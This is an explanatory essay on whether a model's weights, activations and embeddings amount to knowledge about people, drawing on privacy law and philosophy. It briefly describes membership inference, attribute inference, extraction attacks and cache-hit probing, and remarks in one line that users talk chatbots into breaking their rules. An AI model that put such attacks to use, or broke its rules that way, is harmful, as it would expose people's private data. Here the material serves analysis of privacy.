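# When a model's internal representation of a person amounts to knowing things about them

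## What a model can hold about a person, and why it is disputed whether this is knowledge

Neural networks, the kind of software behind chatbots and face recognition, compute with numbers, some of which relate to particular people. A language model may have trained on somebody's life story. While answering a question, it may compute numbers that track the age of the person asking. A face-recognition system converts a photograph into a list of numbers and stores it. People often say that such models "know" things about us. Privacy lawyers, philosophers and researchers who study the insides of models disagree about whether "know" is the right word, partly because they mean different things by it.

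Three invented cases show the range.

A retired teacher asks a chatbot how soon after a knee operation she will be able to climb the stairs to her flat. She mentions her pension and her late husband. She never states her age or sex, but the numbers the model computes while processing her message reflect both.

A local politician has a short biography on a town council's website. A company copied that page and much of the rest of the web into the text it used to train a language model, and the biography left traces in the model.

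A company found a stranger's photograph on a public web page, converted it into a face vector and stored it in a database with millions of others. No employee has ever looked it up.

### Weights, activations and embeddings

The politician's traces are in the model's weights. *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, describes a neural network as layers of nodes joined by edges. Each edge has a weight, which training adjusts. To train a language model, the training procedure takes a stretch of text, has the model assign a probability to every possible next piece, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next piece more probable. Training on the council's page leaves the weights very slightly different from what they would have been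 without it. That difference is the politician's trace, and the model's file has no line devoted to the politician.

A modern language model has billions of weights, and developers cannot adjust chosen ones without risking damage to how the whole model works, according to *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper from Hamburg's data protection commissioner (HmbBfDI). The weights are the same for every user and last as long as anybody keeps a copy. They are stored in a file that only the company's staff can open unless the company publishes it, after which anyone can open it and the company cannot take it back. Anyone who opens the file has to run the model to learn anything about the politician, because they cannot learn it by looking at the numbers.

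The teacher's case is about activations, the numbers a model computes while processing a particular input. The software first cuts her message into tokens, usually fragments of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. Each layer of the network then uses the weights to turn these lists into new ones, mixing in information from earlier in the message. By the later layers, the last token's list reflects much of what came before, including the pension and the late husband. In Llama-2-Chat-13B, a chatbot model that Meta published in 2023, each list has 5,120 entries. The next user's question produces different lists. As *Language Models Model Us* puts it, the model begins every conversation with a blank slate about who is asking, unless the service gives it notes from earlier chats.

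Most activations are discarded once the model finishes its answer. Providers save some of them for a while to avoid processing the same opening text twice. OpenAI's cache stores key-value tensors (the intermediate results that let a model refer back to earlier tokens), but not the tokens themselves. For its newer models, the minimum lifetime is 30 minutes, or 12 hours if the customer pays for it. For some older models, the cache can last up to a day. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists a default lifetime of five minutes and a one-hour option, and each reuse restarts that period.

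These lifetimes matter less than they seem to, because anyone who still has the transcript of the teacher's conversation and the model's weights can run the text through the model again and get practically the same activations.

Reading the model's internal numbers requires access to the running model, so for a commercial chatbot only the provider can do it. For that reason, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) used an open model in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, where they built a display of a chatbot's inferences about its user. An outsider may still learn something without reading the numbers. OpenAI warns developers about "cache-hit probing", in which one user submits candidate texts and looks for signs that the cache already holds a match.

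The stranger's face vector is an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text, a face or a user. (Writers on language models, including HmbBfDI, also use the word for the numbers that represent tokens inside a model.) Engineers train a face-recognition network to produce lists that are close together for photographs of the same person and far apart for photographs of different people. To search the database, the software converts a new photograph into a list and finds the nearest stored lists, counting any within a set distance as a match. Clearview AI built a business on this kind of search, using photographs from the web. An embedding stays in the database until the company deletes it. No one could recognize the stranger by looking at the numbers, but an employee with the database, the same network and another picture of the stranger could quickly find the entry and whatever the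 company filed with it.

### Probes and attacks

Since nobody can read these numbers directly, researchers have built tools to do it. A probe is a small classifier that somebody trains to predict a property from activations or embeddings. To build one for the teacher's age, a researcher would collect many conversations in which the user's age group is on record, run each through the model, and copy out the activations at one layer, usually at the last token. Call that list $x$. The simplest probe is linear. It learns a second list of numbers, $\theta$, of the same length, and computes

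$$p = \sigma(\theta \cdot x)$$

The probe multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and uses the function $\sigma$ to convert the total into a probability between 0 and 1. The researcher then tests the probe on conversations that were not used to train it. If it beats chance, the property is decodable from the activations. The probe is a separate program that learned from labels the researcher supplied, and the model's own weights do not change during this process.

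In a membership inference attack, someone who already has a record, such as the politician's biography, tries to find out whether the company trained its model on it. Models tend to give text from their training data a higher probability than comparable new text. The attacker therefore measures how well the model predicts each token of the biography and compares the score with the one expected from a model that never trained on it, for instance by testing a second model that did not. A successful attack reveals only that the record was in the training data. This is harmless for a council web page, but much less so if the training data consisted of one clinic's patient files, because it would reveal that the person was a patient there.

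Regulators draw different conclusions from this technique. The HmbBfDI treats it as evidence of what the developer used for training, not of what the model stores. The EDPB counts it among the reasons a regulator should not simply accept that a model is anonymous.

In attribute inference, an attacker uses a model, an embedding, or something a person wrote to work out a property the person has not disclosed. *Language Models Model Us* tested this by giving OpenAI's GPT-3.5 about 300 words at a time from old dating profiles and asking, among other things, whether the writer was male or female. Profiles containing words that gave away the writer's gender were removed first. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) includes a similar test, in which a model predicts gender and age bracket from a quarter, half or all of a participant's search history. Somebody could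 also guess from hospital statistics alone that a person recovering from a knee operation is probably over 60. This kind of guess, called imputation, needs no access to the model, which makes it harder to credit the model with the information.

### Four meanings of "the model knows"

Someone who says that the chatbot knows the teacher's age may mean only that its activations carry information about her age. The activations for her message differ in some regular way from those for a younger user's message, so a suitable probe could predict her age group. This is a weak claim, because her message carries the same information and a message can't know anything.

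People who say a model holds information about a person may mean that somebody can get the information out. That depends on who is trying and what they have to work with. Perhaps only a laboratory with the weights, the training data and a large budget could recover a politician's birthplace from the model, or perhaps any voter could get it by typing the politician's name into a chatbot. European law draws the line at the "means reasonably likely to be used", which leaves plenty of room for argument about cost, skill and legality.

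The claim may instead be that the model uses the information, for example that the chatbot gives the teacher a slower recovery timetable because its activations represent her as a woman in her seventies. A probe cannot establish this, since it may pick up a pattern that has no influence on the answer. Researchers test for use by steering. They choose a direction $v$ in the activations that seems to correspond to age, replace $x$ with $x + Nv$ for some strength $N$, let the model finish its answer, and check whether the advice changes.

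Finally, they may mean that somebody has learned it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Privacy and Information Technology* uses the term "epistemic accounts" for theories that define privacy in terms of what others know. On these accounts, a subject has privacy with respect to a set of individuals so long as those individuals do not know the propositions that the subject wants to keep private. The stranger therefore still has privacy with respect to the company's employees, whatever its database contains. The definition leaves open whether software could count as one of the individuals.

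These meanings are not cumulative. The stranger's vector is present and easy to retrieve, yet no one has used it or learned anything from it. The chatbot may use the teacher's age within a second of her pressing "send" without anyone, including her, finding out. Knowledge in the ordinary sense must also be true, which none of the first three meanings guarantees. A chatbot can retain, use and repeat a wrong birthplace.

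### Why the answer matters

The most concrete consequences are legal. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to obtain a copy of their personal data, have errors corrected and, in some circumstances, have the data deleted. Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. If the politician's biography counts as personal data inside the weights, the company may have to disclose or delete it, even though no line of the file is specifically about the politician. HmbBfDI concludes that language models store no personal data, so these rights apply to a chatbot's inputs and outputs but not to the model itself. The EDPB wants regulators to decide case by case, and would call a model anonymous only if the likelihood of getting personal data out of it is insignificant. Germany's federal commissioner, the BfDI (2025), has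 stressed that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim. That does not strictly contradict HmbBfDI, which accepts that models sometimes do this but doubts that it proves they store the data.

Whether the stranger's vector is personal data depends largely on what it means to identify someone. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), adopted in July for public consultation, it means distinguishing a person from others in a given context so that they can be treated differently, which doesn't require a name. The same data can also be personal for one holder and anonymous for another. The vector is then very likely personal data for the company that can search it, but perhaps not for somebody who has only the numbers and can't compare them with a face. New legislation may not settle much of this. White's *EU member states finalize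 negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (October 2026) reports that the member states' position on the Digital Omnibus, a package of proposed changes to EU digital law, keeps the existing definition of personal data.

Claims of surveillance depend on the same ambiguity. On the access account, people lose privacy only when someone actually accesses their information, so a company that scans a million conversations with software and shows nobody the results has invaded no one's privacy. The same company may have wronged everyone whose conversations it scanned if, as the control account holds, losing control over the information is enough. Systems that make such guesses on purpose are already in wide use. ChatGPT has a separate model that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* lists its signals, which include the age of the account,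 the times of day when the user is active, and the user's stated age. *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users* (Panzer, 2026) dates the rollout to January 2026. OpenAI built that system to learn something about its users, whereas the teacher's age is reflected in the activations as an unintended by-product, and it is not obvious that the two deserve the same name.

The dispute also matters to interpretability researchers, who try to work out what the numbers inside a model represent. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines a "user model" as the set of inferences a language model makes about the user during their interaction. Some researchers think companies should show users this model, because it may include attributes such as sex or ethnicity that people would want to see or correct. But a display built on probes is only as reliable as the assumption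 that when a probe can predict an attribute, the model has inferred it. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) disputes that assumption for the best-known results on user attributes, and concludes that the published accuracies can neither establish a user model nor rule one out.

### Four views

There are four positions on these questions. The first is that software reveals nothing about a person until a human looks at its output. The second, which HmbBfDI defends for language models, is that a trained model holds patterns and no information about people. The third, which starts from the EDPB's reasoning, is that a model already holds any information about a person that someone can retrieve from it by realistic means. The fourth is that a model knows something about a person if it relies on that as information when it produces an answer.

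## The view that nothing is revealed until a human looks

On this view, a company that stores a stranger's face vector learns something about the stranger only when an employee runs a search and reads the result. Likewise, the chatbot's activations reveal nothing about the retired teacher's age unless someone trains a probe, runs it on her conversation and reads the output.

Lawyers and philosophers developed this view in debates about government surveillance, long before anyone applied it to chatbots. Two of its best-known statements appeared in American newspapers nine days apart.

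### Posner and Fried on the NSA's scans

In December 2005 President George W. Bush admitted that the National Security Agency had been monitoring communications between the United States and other countries without court orders. Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, thought the outcry was misplaced. He wrote in *Our Domestic Intelligence Crisis* (2005) that machine collection and processing of data "cannot, as such, invade privacy". One of his reasons was that a computer is not sentient, so nobody has seen data that only a computer has processed. His other reason was that the agencies collect far more than their officers could read, so computers first search it for names, addresses and phone numbers that might matter, and no officer ever sees most of it.

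The practical reason is stronger because it does not depend on any theory of what computers are. In *Would You Mind Being Watched by Machines?*, Müller (2009) recalls that the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, steamed open letters, employed people to read them, and checked all mail arriving from the West. If a machine had read the letters and passed one in ten thousand on to a person, nearly everyone who wrote from the West would have been better off.

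Posner went further than the view requires. He thought officers should be free to read whatever the computers picked out, and that the only valid ground for stopping them was the fear that they would blackmail or intimidate the administration's political enemies. He considered that danger remote because Washington leaks so much. A reader can reject all of this and still accept his claim about machines. Many lawyers do accept it. Ian Kerr (2019), in *Schrödinger's Robot*, calls it the "received view" and cites, among others, Bruce Boyden, who argued that under federal wiretap law nobody has intercepted a message without at least the potential for a human to become aware of its contents. (Ian Kerr rejects the received view. Orin Kerr, a different law professor, has built a legal test on something close to it.)

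Charles Fried, a Harvard law professor who had been Ronald Reagan's solicitor general, admitted in *The case for surveillance* (Fried, 2005) that he was guessing at how the program worked. He supposed that computers constantly scanned all international electronic communications, and that certain keywords, addresses or patterns triggered a closer look. At the broadest stage, he thought, probably no human was involved. He asked whether such "impersonal" screening truly violates anyone's privacy and, if it does not, at what later stage real concerns begin. He also noted that ordinary court orders fit the program badly because they authorize surveillance of a known target, while the program was meant to find targets.

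It is a little surprising that Fried asked the question, because his earlier philosophical work helped found the control account of privacy, and the scan looks much worse under that account.

Another argument for machines is that they are harder to corrupt than people. Open Rights Group's *Automate and chill* attributes to David Omand, a former head of GCHQ (Britain's counterpart to the NSA), the view that computers do not get curious and that nobody can bribe or blackmail them. The article replies that European data protection law draws no distinction between machine and human access. Omand's point is also weaker for language models than it was for keyword filters, because users regularly talk language models into breaking their rules.

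A better version of the argument concerns how much the software reports to people. *Filtered Dragnets and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment* (2024) describes searches of private databases that report details only once the software reaches a high threshold of confidence, such as the "probable cause" that police need for a warrant, and that withhold details unlikely to bear on the investigation. It argues that such searches avoid many of the usual problems of mass surveillance. An officer who follows a suspect for a week, by contrast, cannot avoid seeing irrelevant details too.

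Google made a cruder form of the argument when it launched Gmail, whose software read each message to place an advertisement beside it. Schneier on Security's *Surveillance by Algorithm* (2014) quotes a Google executive who compared worrying about this to worrying that your dog has seen you naked. The comparison is poor in at least one respect, since software, unlike a dog, can put someone on a list. The article also reports that the NSA did not count data as "collected" until its computers had singled out a particular person. Schneier still considers the practice a serious invasion of privacy.

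### Macnish's unread diary

Posner and Fried left it unclear what privacy is if a machine can go through all of somebody's letters without reducing it. The philosopher Kevin Macnish supplied an answer in *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World* (2018). Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had revealed in 2013 how much internet traffic the NSA and GCHQ were gathering, and Macnish noticed that the agencies and their critics were defining privacy differently. Critics held that the agencies had invaded everyone's privacy by taking control of the data, while the agencies held that they had invaded only the privacy of the people whose data an analyst opened. Macnish thinks the agencies had the right definition, but that it excuses them much less than they supposed.

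Macnish asks the reader to imagine someone who leaves a diary in a coffee shop, returns half an hour later and panics on finding it on a stranger's table. The stranger explains that she picked it up to keep it safe and did not open it. The owner feels enormous relief. Macnish thinks the relief is justified because the owner lost control of the diary for half an hour but lost no privacy, since nobody learned anything from it.

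Macnish then varies the ending and makes the owner a public figure. In one version, the stranger reads the diary and says nothing. In another, she reads it and demands £100,000 to keep quiet. In a third, she never opens it, but she guesses from the owner's face that the contents are scandalous, pretends to have read them and makes the same demand. The owner loses control in every version, but loses privacy only in the two where the stranger reads the diary. He adds that the bluff harms the owner more than the silent reading does.

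Julie Inness, in Macnish's view the most thorough defender of the control account, had objected that this view treats real violations as mere threats. In her example, a peeping Tom looks through a woman's bedroom window, but she hides under the bed before he can see her. Inness thinks he has still violated her privacy. Macnish agrees, because the man has looked into a private space, but says that her having to hide is a separate wrong. He compares the case to a spy who points a laser microphone at a couple's window. If the husband suspects this and plays music against the glass, Macnish says, the spy has behaved badly but heard nothing, and the couple's conversation is still private.

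Inness had also argued that people do not lose privacy by sharing a letter with a friend. Macnish thinks they do, and that they willingly give it up in exchange for intimacy. The example matters to his case because the letter's owner has less privacy afterwards despite staying in control, whereas the owner of the unread diary lost control without losing privacy.

Macnish offers two explanations for why losing a diary feels like a violation even if no privacy is lost when nobody reads it. One is that privacy protects other things, above all security, and people can lose those without anybody reading a word. Somebody who has written about being gay in an intolerant society stops feeling safe as soon as the diary goes missing. People who think the state may hold their messages stay away from demonstrations. Jeremy Bentham designed a prison around this effect, so that inmates who could not tell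 whether a guard was watching would behave as if one always was.

The other explanation is risk. Macnish draws on Jonathan Wolff, who sorts risky situations by who decides, who gains and who bears any harm. While I hold my own diary, I fill all three roles, as a celebrity does in choosing whether to sell their wedding photographs. Once a stranger has the diary, she decides whether to sell its secrets and keeps the money, while the owner bears the harm. Wolff puts bankers before the crash of 2007–08 in the stranger's position, because they were gambling with other people's money. The owner is therefore right to feel vulnerable, and if there is no way to find out whether the stranger has read the diary, it is prudent to assume that she has.

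This is the most defensible form of the view, because someone can hold it without believing that mass collection is harmless. Macnish says mass collection may be worse than an invasion of privacy. He thinks critics made the wrong accusation against the agencies. The agencies could readily answer that nobody had read your email, which let them avoid the right accusation.

Some philosophers think this still concedes too much to the view. Munch thinks epistemic accounts, which define privacy by what others know, plausibly explain when someone has less privacy but fit poorly with common judgments about which acts violate the *right* to privacy. If a burglar steals a diary and is arrested before opening it, he has learned nothing. Many people would still say that he violated his victim's right to privacy, and didn't merely take her property and disturb her peace of mind.

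The access account also assumes that whoever accesses the information is human, as Macnish points out in his last paragraph. If a scan by software counts as access too, then by his own definition the agencies committed a "gross violation" against everybody whose data they scanned. So the account cannot establish Posner's conclusion without a further premise about who or what can access information. Macnish later supplied one by requiring that the information reach somebody who can understand what it means, which he thought automated systems could not do.

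### Orin Kerr's filter test

American courts need a test that is easier to apply than a theory of understanding. The Fourth Amendment restricts government searches more or less strictly depending on their size. It provides no oversight if there was no search, ordinarily requires a warrant for a small search, and prohibits limitless searches altogether. So when a government agent filters a database of a hundred million people and gets back a dozen names, it matters a great deal whether the agent has searched a hundred million people or twelve.

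In *Data Scanning and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), Orin Kerr argues that courts should measure the search mainly by the filter's settings. In his view, a search extends as far as the information it exposes to human observation, whether expressly or by implication. Neither the amount of data scanned nor the literal content of the output alone determines the extent of the search. In an earlier abstract, posted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Revised Version of "Data Scanning and the Fourth Amendment"* (2025), Kerr adds that an agent has searched a piece of the scanned data only if the agent set the filter to expose that specific information.

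*Data Mining, Dog Sniffs, and the Fourth Amendment* (2014), a note in the Harvard Law Review, describes a hypothetical case in which an algorithm searches all the personal data available to the government and flags someone who has recently bought fertilizer and a large truck and has emailed an address in Lebanon. An agent sees the flag and pulls the person's bank records, purchases, recent web visits and contacts. The suspect turns out to be a farmer who wanted an uncle's advice about expanding the farm.

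Suppose the algorithm outputs only the farmer's name. Because the agent knows how the filter was set, the agent can infer three facts from the name: the fertilizer, the truck and the email. At this stage, the search of the farmer extends to those three facts. Counting only the literal output would make it hardly a search at all, while counting the whole database would make it a search of the entire population. The search of the farmer grows a great deal when the agent opens the bank records. The agent learns almost nothing about everyone else, only that they did not do all three things.

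If the agent loosens the filter to flag anyone who has emailed Lebanon, the software processes the same data, but the search becomes far larger. An empty output can also reveal something by implication. If the agent filters one woman's location history for visits to a particular clinic and gets no results, the agent has learned that her records show no visit. Under a test that considered only the output, the agent would have learned nothing.

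Kerr applies the test to several techniques, including geofence warrants (demands to identify every phone in a given area at a given time), reverse keyword searches (to identify everyone who searched for a given phrase) and artificial intelligence queries. In *Final Version, "Data Scanning and the Fourth Amendment"* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), he wrote that an answer might come sooner than he had expected, because the Supreme Court had agreed in January to hear *United States v. Chatrie*, a geofence case, and could use it to settle how warrants work for such scans.

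A filter that runs on inferences would raise a problem for the test that the farmer's case does not. Suppose that police used a provider's model to list every user over 70 who seems to live alone. The teacher never mentioned her age, so there was no record of it for the filter to expose. An officer reading the list would still learn that she is probably over 70, and under a test that counts what people learn by implication, that should be part of the search. If the model guessed wrong about another user, the officer would form a false belief, and it is less clear what the search would have exposed.

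### Müller's dilemma

The philosopher Vincent Müller thinks data mining cannot be defended by saying that a machine does the analysis, whatever the machine is like. He starts from the fact that governments and companies analyze people's data with data-mining software. The software either understands what it analyzes or does not. If it does, it has breached people's privacy. If it does not, a human must complete the analysis, which also breaches their privacy. So data mining breaches privacy either way. Müller points out that the argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise.

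Müller says little about machines that understand, because when he wrote the article in 2007 he thought almost everyone agreed that computers didn't. But the premise doesn't follow from his argument. He argues that a privacy violation requires somebody to understand the information, while the premise holds only if understanding is enough for a violation. He also says that privacy concerns access by other persons, so a defender could reply that a machine that understands still isn't a person.

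That reply may be needed more often now. "It doesn't understand" was easy to say about keyword filters, but it is much harder to base a whole theory of privacy on that claim when software can summarize a diary, answer questions about it and infer things its author left out.

Müller's argument rests mainly on the other half, which he supports with statistical evidence. Software that looks for something very rare and very dangerous must be set to miss as few cases as possible, so it flags many innocent people. He cites a 2006 Washington Post report that a US terrorism list held 325,000 names. Officials replied that the list covered just over 200,000 people, because some appeared under several spellings. Müller thinks almost all of them must have been innocent. He also quotes specialists who said that agencies should not base a decision on data mining alone or let it trigger law enforcement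 automatically, which means that somebody has to look at the records.

Even if all of that is true, a human looks only at the records of the farmer and the other people on the list, and Posner and Fried never denied that a person reads those. Müller's conclusion is about everybody whose data the software processed, and the need for a human check does not support a conclusion that broad. He does have a good argument that the scan and the check are one operation, which is pointless without the human, and that the law should therefore regulate all of it. But it does not follow that a person whose messages the software scanned and did not flag has less privacy than before.

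His stronger objection concerns the step from the software's flag to the human check. If the flag means little until a person has checked it, then it is a poor reason for allowing a person to check. An agency should have grounds before it reads the farmer's bank records, not have to read them to find out whether it had grounds. The high threshold in *Filtered Dragnets* is one way to avoid this problem, but it works only if the software is as accurate as the threshold assumes.

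### When the machine acts and nobody reads

Müller's claim that a human "must" complete the analysis reflected what software could do at the time and what experts thought agencies ought to do. An organization can leave the human out, as when a bank's fraud software blocks a card without human review. *What's Wrong with Automated Influence* (Benn and Lazar, 2021) defines "automated influence" as the use of AI to collect and analyze people's data and deliver interventions that shape their behavior. Software that chooses a recommendation or an advertisement in this way sends it straight to the person whose data it analyzed. In these cases the second half of the dilemma is false.

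Oddly, this makes the view Müller was arguing against harder to defend. The software has treated people differently because of what their data contained, which is much of what they feared when they worried about someone reading it. That remains true even if, as defenders of the view can say, nobody lost any privacy because nobody learned anything.

The ACLU, the American civil liberties group, argues that we dislike monitoring because we fear what it may lead to in our lives, not because there is anything special about people or intelligence. On that account, human readers mattered in the past because a letter could not harm its author unless a person read it.

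Macnish can answer that harm without access is still harm, but of a different kind, like the harm done by the stranger who bluffs about having read the diary. The comparison does not quite work, because the bluffer never opened the diary and would have demanded £100,000 whatever was in it. The bank's software, by contrast, blocks the card because of the pattern of purchases and would have let a different pattern through. If a stranger's behavior depended on the contents of the diary in that way, the owner would conclude that the stranger had read it.

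Ian Kerr argues that machines can reduce a person's privacy. He starts from an epistemic account of privacy and argues that some robots and AI systems form beliefs about people through processes that reliably lead to true ones, which many philosophers think is enough for knowledge. These systems can then act on those beliefs, with no human involved, in ways that affect people's chances in life. He thinks this is enough to reduce privacy, even if the systems are not conscious. He leaves aside most questions about when reducing someone's privacy is wrong.

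A defender of the human-observer view will ask what "belief" means here. A porch light with a motion sensor reliably detects people walking past and responds by switching on. If so simple a device can have beliefs about passers-by, it is hard to see why anybody should mind a machine having them. If it can't, Kerr needs to say what the bank's software has that the light lacks. Complexity is the obvious candidate, but it is a matter of degree, and the human-observer view at least offers a sharp line.

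The defender can also point out that somebody often does see the result. When the card fails, the shop assistant learns that something is wrong with the account. In Orin Kerr's terms, the software has exposed a little information by implication. But this reply handles only some cases. If the chatbot gives the teacher a slower recovery timetable because its activations represent her as a woman in her seventies, the only person who reads the answer is the teacher, who already knows her age.

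### Can an agency know what its software has found?

A different challenge holds that the organization using the software knows things, with the software as part of it, whether or not the software itself knows anything. *Taking Diaries and Analyzing Every Word* (Sattlecker, 2022), a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, builds this argument on a thought experiment by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook that he always carries, and he consults it when he needs directions. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, so the information in it is part of what he believes, even though it is outside his head. For this to be true, the notebook has to be reliable, and Otto has to trust it and have it within easy reach.

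Sattlecker replaces Otto's notebook with a device that Otto has programmed to go through the personal files on Linda's computer and write notes about her, which he can read whenever he likes. If Otto reads a note, he has clearly accessed Linda's information. Sattlecker says that the unread notes play the same part as something Otto has memorized but isn't thinking about, so Otto and the device together have the information.

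Sattlecker argues that the NSA stands in the same relation to its computers. Its staff coordinate their work around a shared aim, national security, so the agency can count as a single agent with the software as one of its parts. The software does a job that an employee would otherwise have done, and if an employee had gone through the messages, nobody would doubt that the agency had accessed them. Sattlecker thinks storing and copying data may count as access too, though he considers analysis a much stronger case. By this reasoning, the company with the stranger's face vector may have accessed information about the stranger before anyone ran a search.

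Sattlecker concedes that his argument needs more defense than he gives it, and he does not argue at length for the theory of extended minds. Richard Heersmink, on whom he draws, doubts that a laboratory full of people with different intentions forms a single agent, and a large intelligence service might not form one for the same reason. Sattlecker replies that shared goals may be enough. He also allows that someone could accept that extended agents exist and still deny that they can diminish privacy.

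The defender could object that the argument proves too much, since a phone company's computer goes through every customer's calls to work out the bill and, as Müller says, it would seem silly to worry about that. But Sattlecker can reply that the phone company does access the calls, and that nobody minds because customers agreed to it for the sake of the bill. Müller himself points out that this permission does not cover any other analysis of the same records.

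A better answer is based on how the notes got there. Heersmink explains that Otto and his notebook form one agent because Otto uses information that he made himself. He once knew each fact and wrote it down so he could look it up later. He has never known what is in the unread notes about Linda, and may not know that they exist. They are more like the books in a library he has joined. Membership lets him learn what is in the books, but he doesn't know it until he reads them.

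That seems right about notes that sit unread in a database, and probably about the face vector too. It is less convincing once the device acts on what it finds. Suppose it declines Linda's invitations on Otto's behalf because of something in her files. Even if Otto never reads the note, it now guides what he and his device do, just as the directions in the old notebook guided him across town. The defender can still insist that Otto himself has learned nothing about Linda, but that may not reassure her, since she has noticed that he no longer comes to dinner.

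## The view that a model holds patterns, not information about people

Posner, Fried and Macnish took for granted that the agencies' computers were full of information about people. A bolder view is that a trained model's weights contain nothing about the politician that anyone could read, because training turned the council's web page, along with much of the rest of the web, into general patterns of language.

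Lawyers at a German regulator wrote the best-known legal version of this view. Computer scientists who study the confidentiality of statistics had reached a related position years earlier, while trying to work out what a medical study reveals about its participants.

### Mia Müller in pieces

HmbBfDI published its discussion paper on July 15, 2024. Six weeks later, Bloomberg Law's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024) called the paper's conclusion controversial. The discussion paper first distinguishes the model from the chatbot built around it. A chatbot also has an interface, input and output filters, and often a search tool whose results the software adds to the user's question. If the chatbot gets the politician's birthplace from the council's page, its answer is not evidence about what the weights contain.

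The paper then explains tokens with the German sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller has lied"), which a typical tokenizer cuts into M, ia, Mü, ller, hat, gel, ogen and a full stop. According to HmbBfDI, the model doesn't store the whole name anywhere, only relations between the pieces that it learned in training. After "Mü", the piece "ller" is more likely than "he", which would make *Mühe* (effort). After "gel", the piece "ogen" is likely in one context and "b", for *gelb* (yellow), in another. In the regulator's view, these relations are facts about German, not about anyone called Mia Müller.

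The last step of the argument concerns what the law counts as personal data. The EU's Court of Justice has included many strings that mean nothing to a casual reader, such as IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers. Similarly, anyone with a library's database can find a borrower from the number on their card. HmbBfDI thinks such strings count because their function is "targeted association", meaning that each one stands for a particular person or for something of theirs. In its view, tokens and the relations between them have no such function, so the weights hold no information that relates to a person. The usual legal question, whether somebody could identify the person by reasonable means, therefore doesn't arise.

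The view that a language model holds no personal data is convenient for businesses. It implies that a company does not process personal data just by keeping a model on its server. It also implies that if the developer broke the law in training the model, the developer is responsible and the company may still use it. The EDPB does not accept this view as a general rule.

### Do the pieces still add up to a fact?

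The token argument would also imply that a printed biography holds no information about its subject, because it consists of letters and no letter is about anybody. HmbBfDI could answer that a page keeps its letters in order, whereas a model keeps only relations between tokens, but those relations extend beyond neighboring tokens. All the preceding text, including any person's name in it, affects which token is likely to come next. This is why "gel" can become a word for lying in one sentence and a color in another. If the weights make the right town the most likely continuation of the politician's name followed by "was born in", and make it less likely after other names, then they link the name to the fact, whether the name is one token or four.

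In a footnote that supports the same conclusion, HmbBfDI cites an experiment by Anthropic, whose researchers found a feature inside a model that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they changed it, the chatbot talked about the bridge whatever the user had asked. The bridge's name is several words long, yet the model had formed something that stood for the bridge as a whole, so splitting a name into pieces does not prevent a model from representing what it refers to. The experiment does not show that a model has anything similar for a local politician, who turns up in far less text than a famous bridge.

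The regulator has a stronger case when it says that training loses information. Anyone with the key to an encrypted file can recover the whole original, but no key can recover the full training text from a model's weights. Still, a model could lose nearly all of its training text and retain a few passages, and the loss of the rest would do little to reassure a person described in one of them.

Two courts disagreed within a week, in copyright cases, about whether a model stores the works it was trained on. Simmons & Simmons' *Do LLMs actually store data?* (2025) reports that the English High Court ruled on November 4, 2025, that the model behind an image generator did not. On November 11, a Munich court ruled that OpenAI had reproduced the lyrics of nine songs inside its model, because simple prompts made the model output them almost in full. The Munich court compared the model to an MP3 file,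 which is also an inexact version of a song.

Simmons & Simmons, a law firm that sides with Hamburg, rejects the comparison because an MP3 file always decodes to the same result, while a language model works with probabilities. This distinction is weak because the weights produce practically the same probabilities every time they are given the same text. Randomness enters afterwards, when the software picks a token, and an operator can set the software to always pick the most likely one. The fact that the weights are only numbers doesn't help either. Baden-Württemberg's regulator noted in October 2024 that numbers that encode data may identify a person, according to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*.

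HmbBfDI also doubts that the law would count extracting personal details from a model, which researchers have sometimes done, as a reasonable means of identification. Extraction attacks need expertise, may break German criminal law, and require the training data to confirm that the output was copied, not invented. One research team put the cost of its attack at $200, but the regulator objects that this covered the team's 25 million queries and not its time, its expertise or the work of checking the results against nine terabytes of text. Domingo-Ferrer (2025) similarly complains that lawmakers assume releasing a trained model is about as risky as releasing the data, although somebody has to attack the model to infer anything about the data.

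These arguments are about how hard it is to extract information from a model, which matters only if the model contains information to extract. They also hold for some facts and not for others. A voter can type the politician's name into a chatbot and get the right birthplace without attacking the model, then check the answer on the council's website without seeing the training data. How much a particular model retains has to be measured, and cannot be worked out in advance from an argument about tokens.

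### The smoker who never took part

In 2023, Denmark's data protection authority had already reached the same conclusion as Hamburg's, with a shorter argument. It compared a model to a statistical report, which is not personal data if it contains only conclusions and totals.

Totals can still reveal information about one person. Nissim, Steinke and colleagues (2018), in *Differential Privacy*, imagine two professors who publish figures about the same university. In March, one writes that 202 of its 3,005 first-year students come from families earning over $350,000 a year. In April, the other gives the figure as 201 of 3,004. A student who reads both articles concludes that someone from one of those families has left. She asks around, learns that it was John, and tells her classmates that his parents probably earn over $350,000.

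The professors' totals revealed information about John because he was counted in them. In *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, Dwork (2011) gives a contrasting example. A study finds that smoking causes cancer, and a smoker called Mary has to pay more for insurance whether or not she took part in the study. Dwork accepts that the finding harmed Mary but argues that her participation did not. The finding may also help her by persuading her to quit smoking.

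A rule that protected Mary from this would end medical research. The statistician Tore Dalenius proposed roughly such a rule in 1977, under which a published statistic should not let anybody determine a fact about a person more accurately than they could without it. *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, a doctoral thesis, explains why nobody can follow it and still learn anything. If the published result has to stay exactly the same whichever single record we change, it also has to stay the same after we have replaced every record one by one, so it cannot depend on the data at all.

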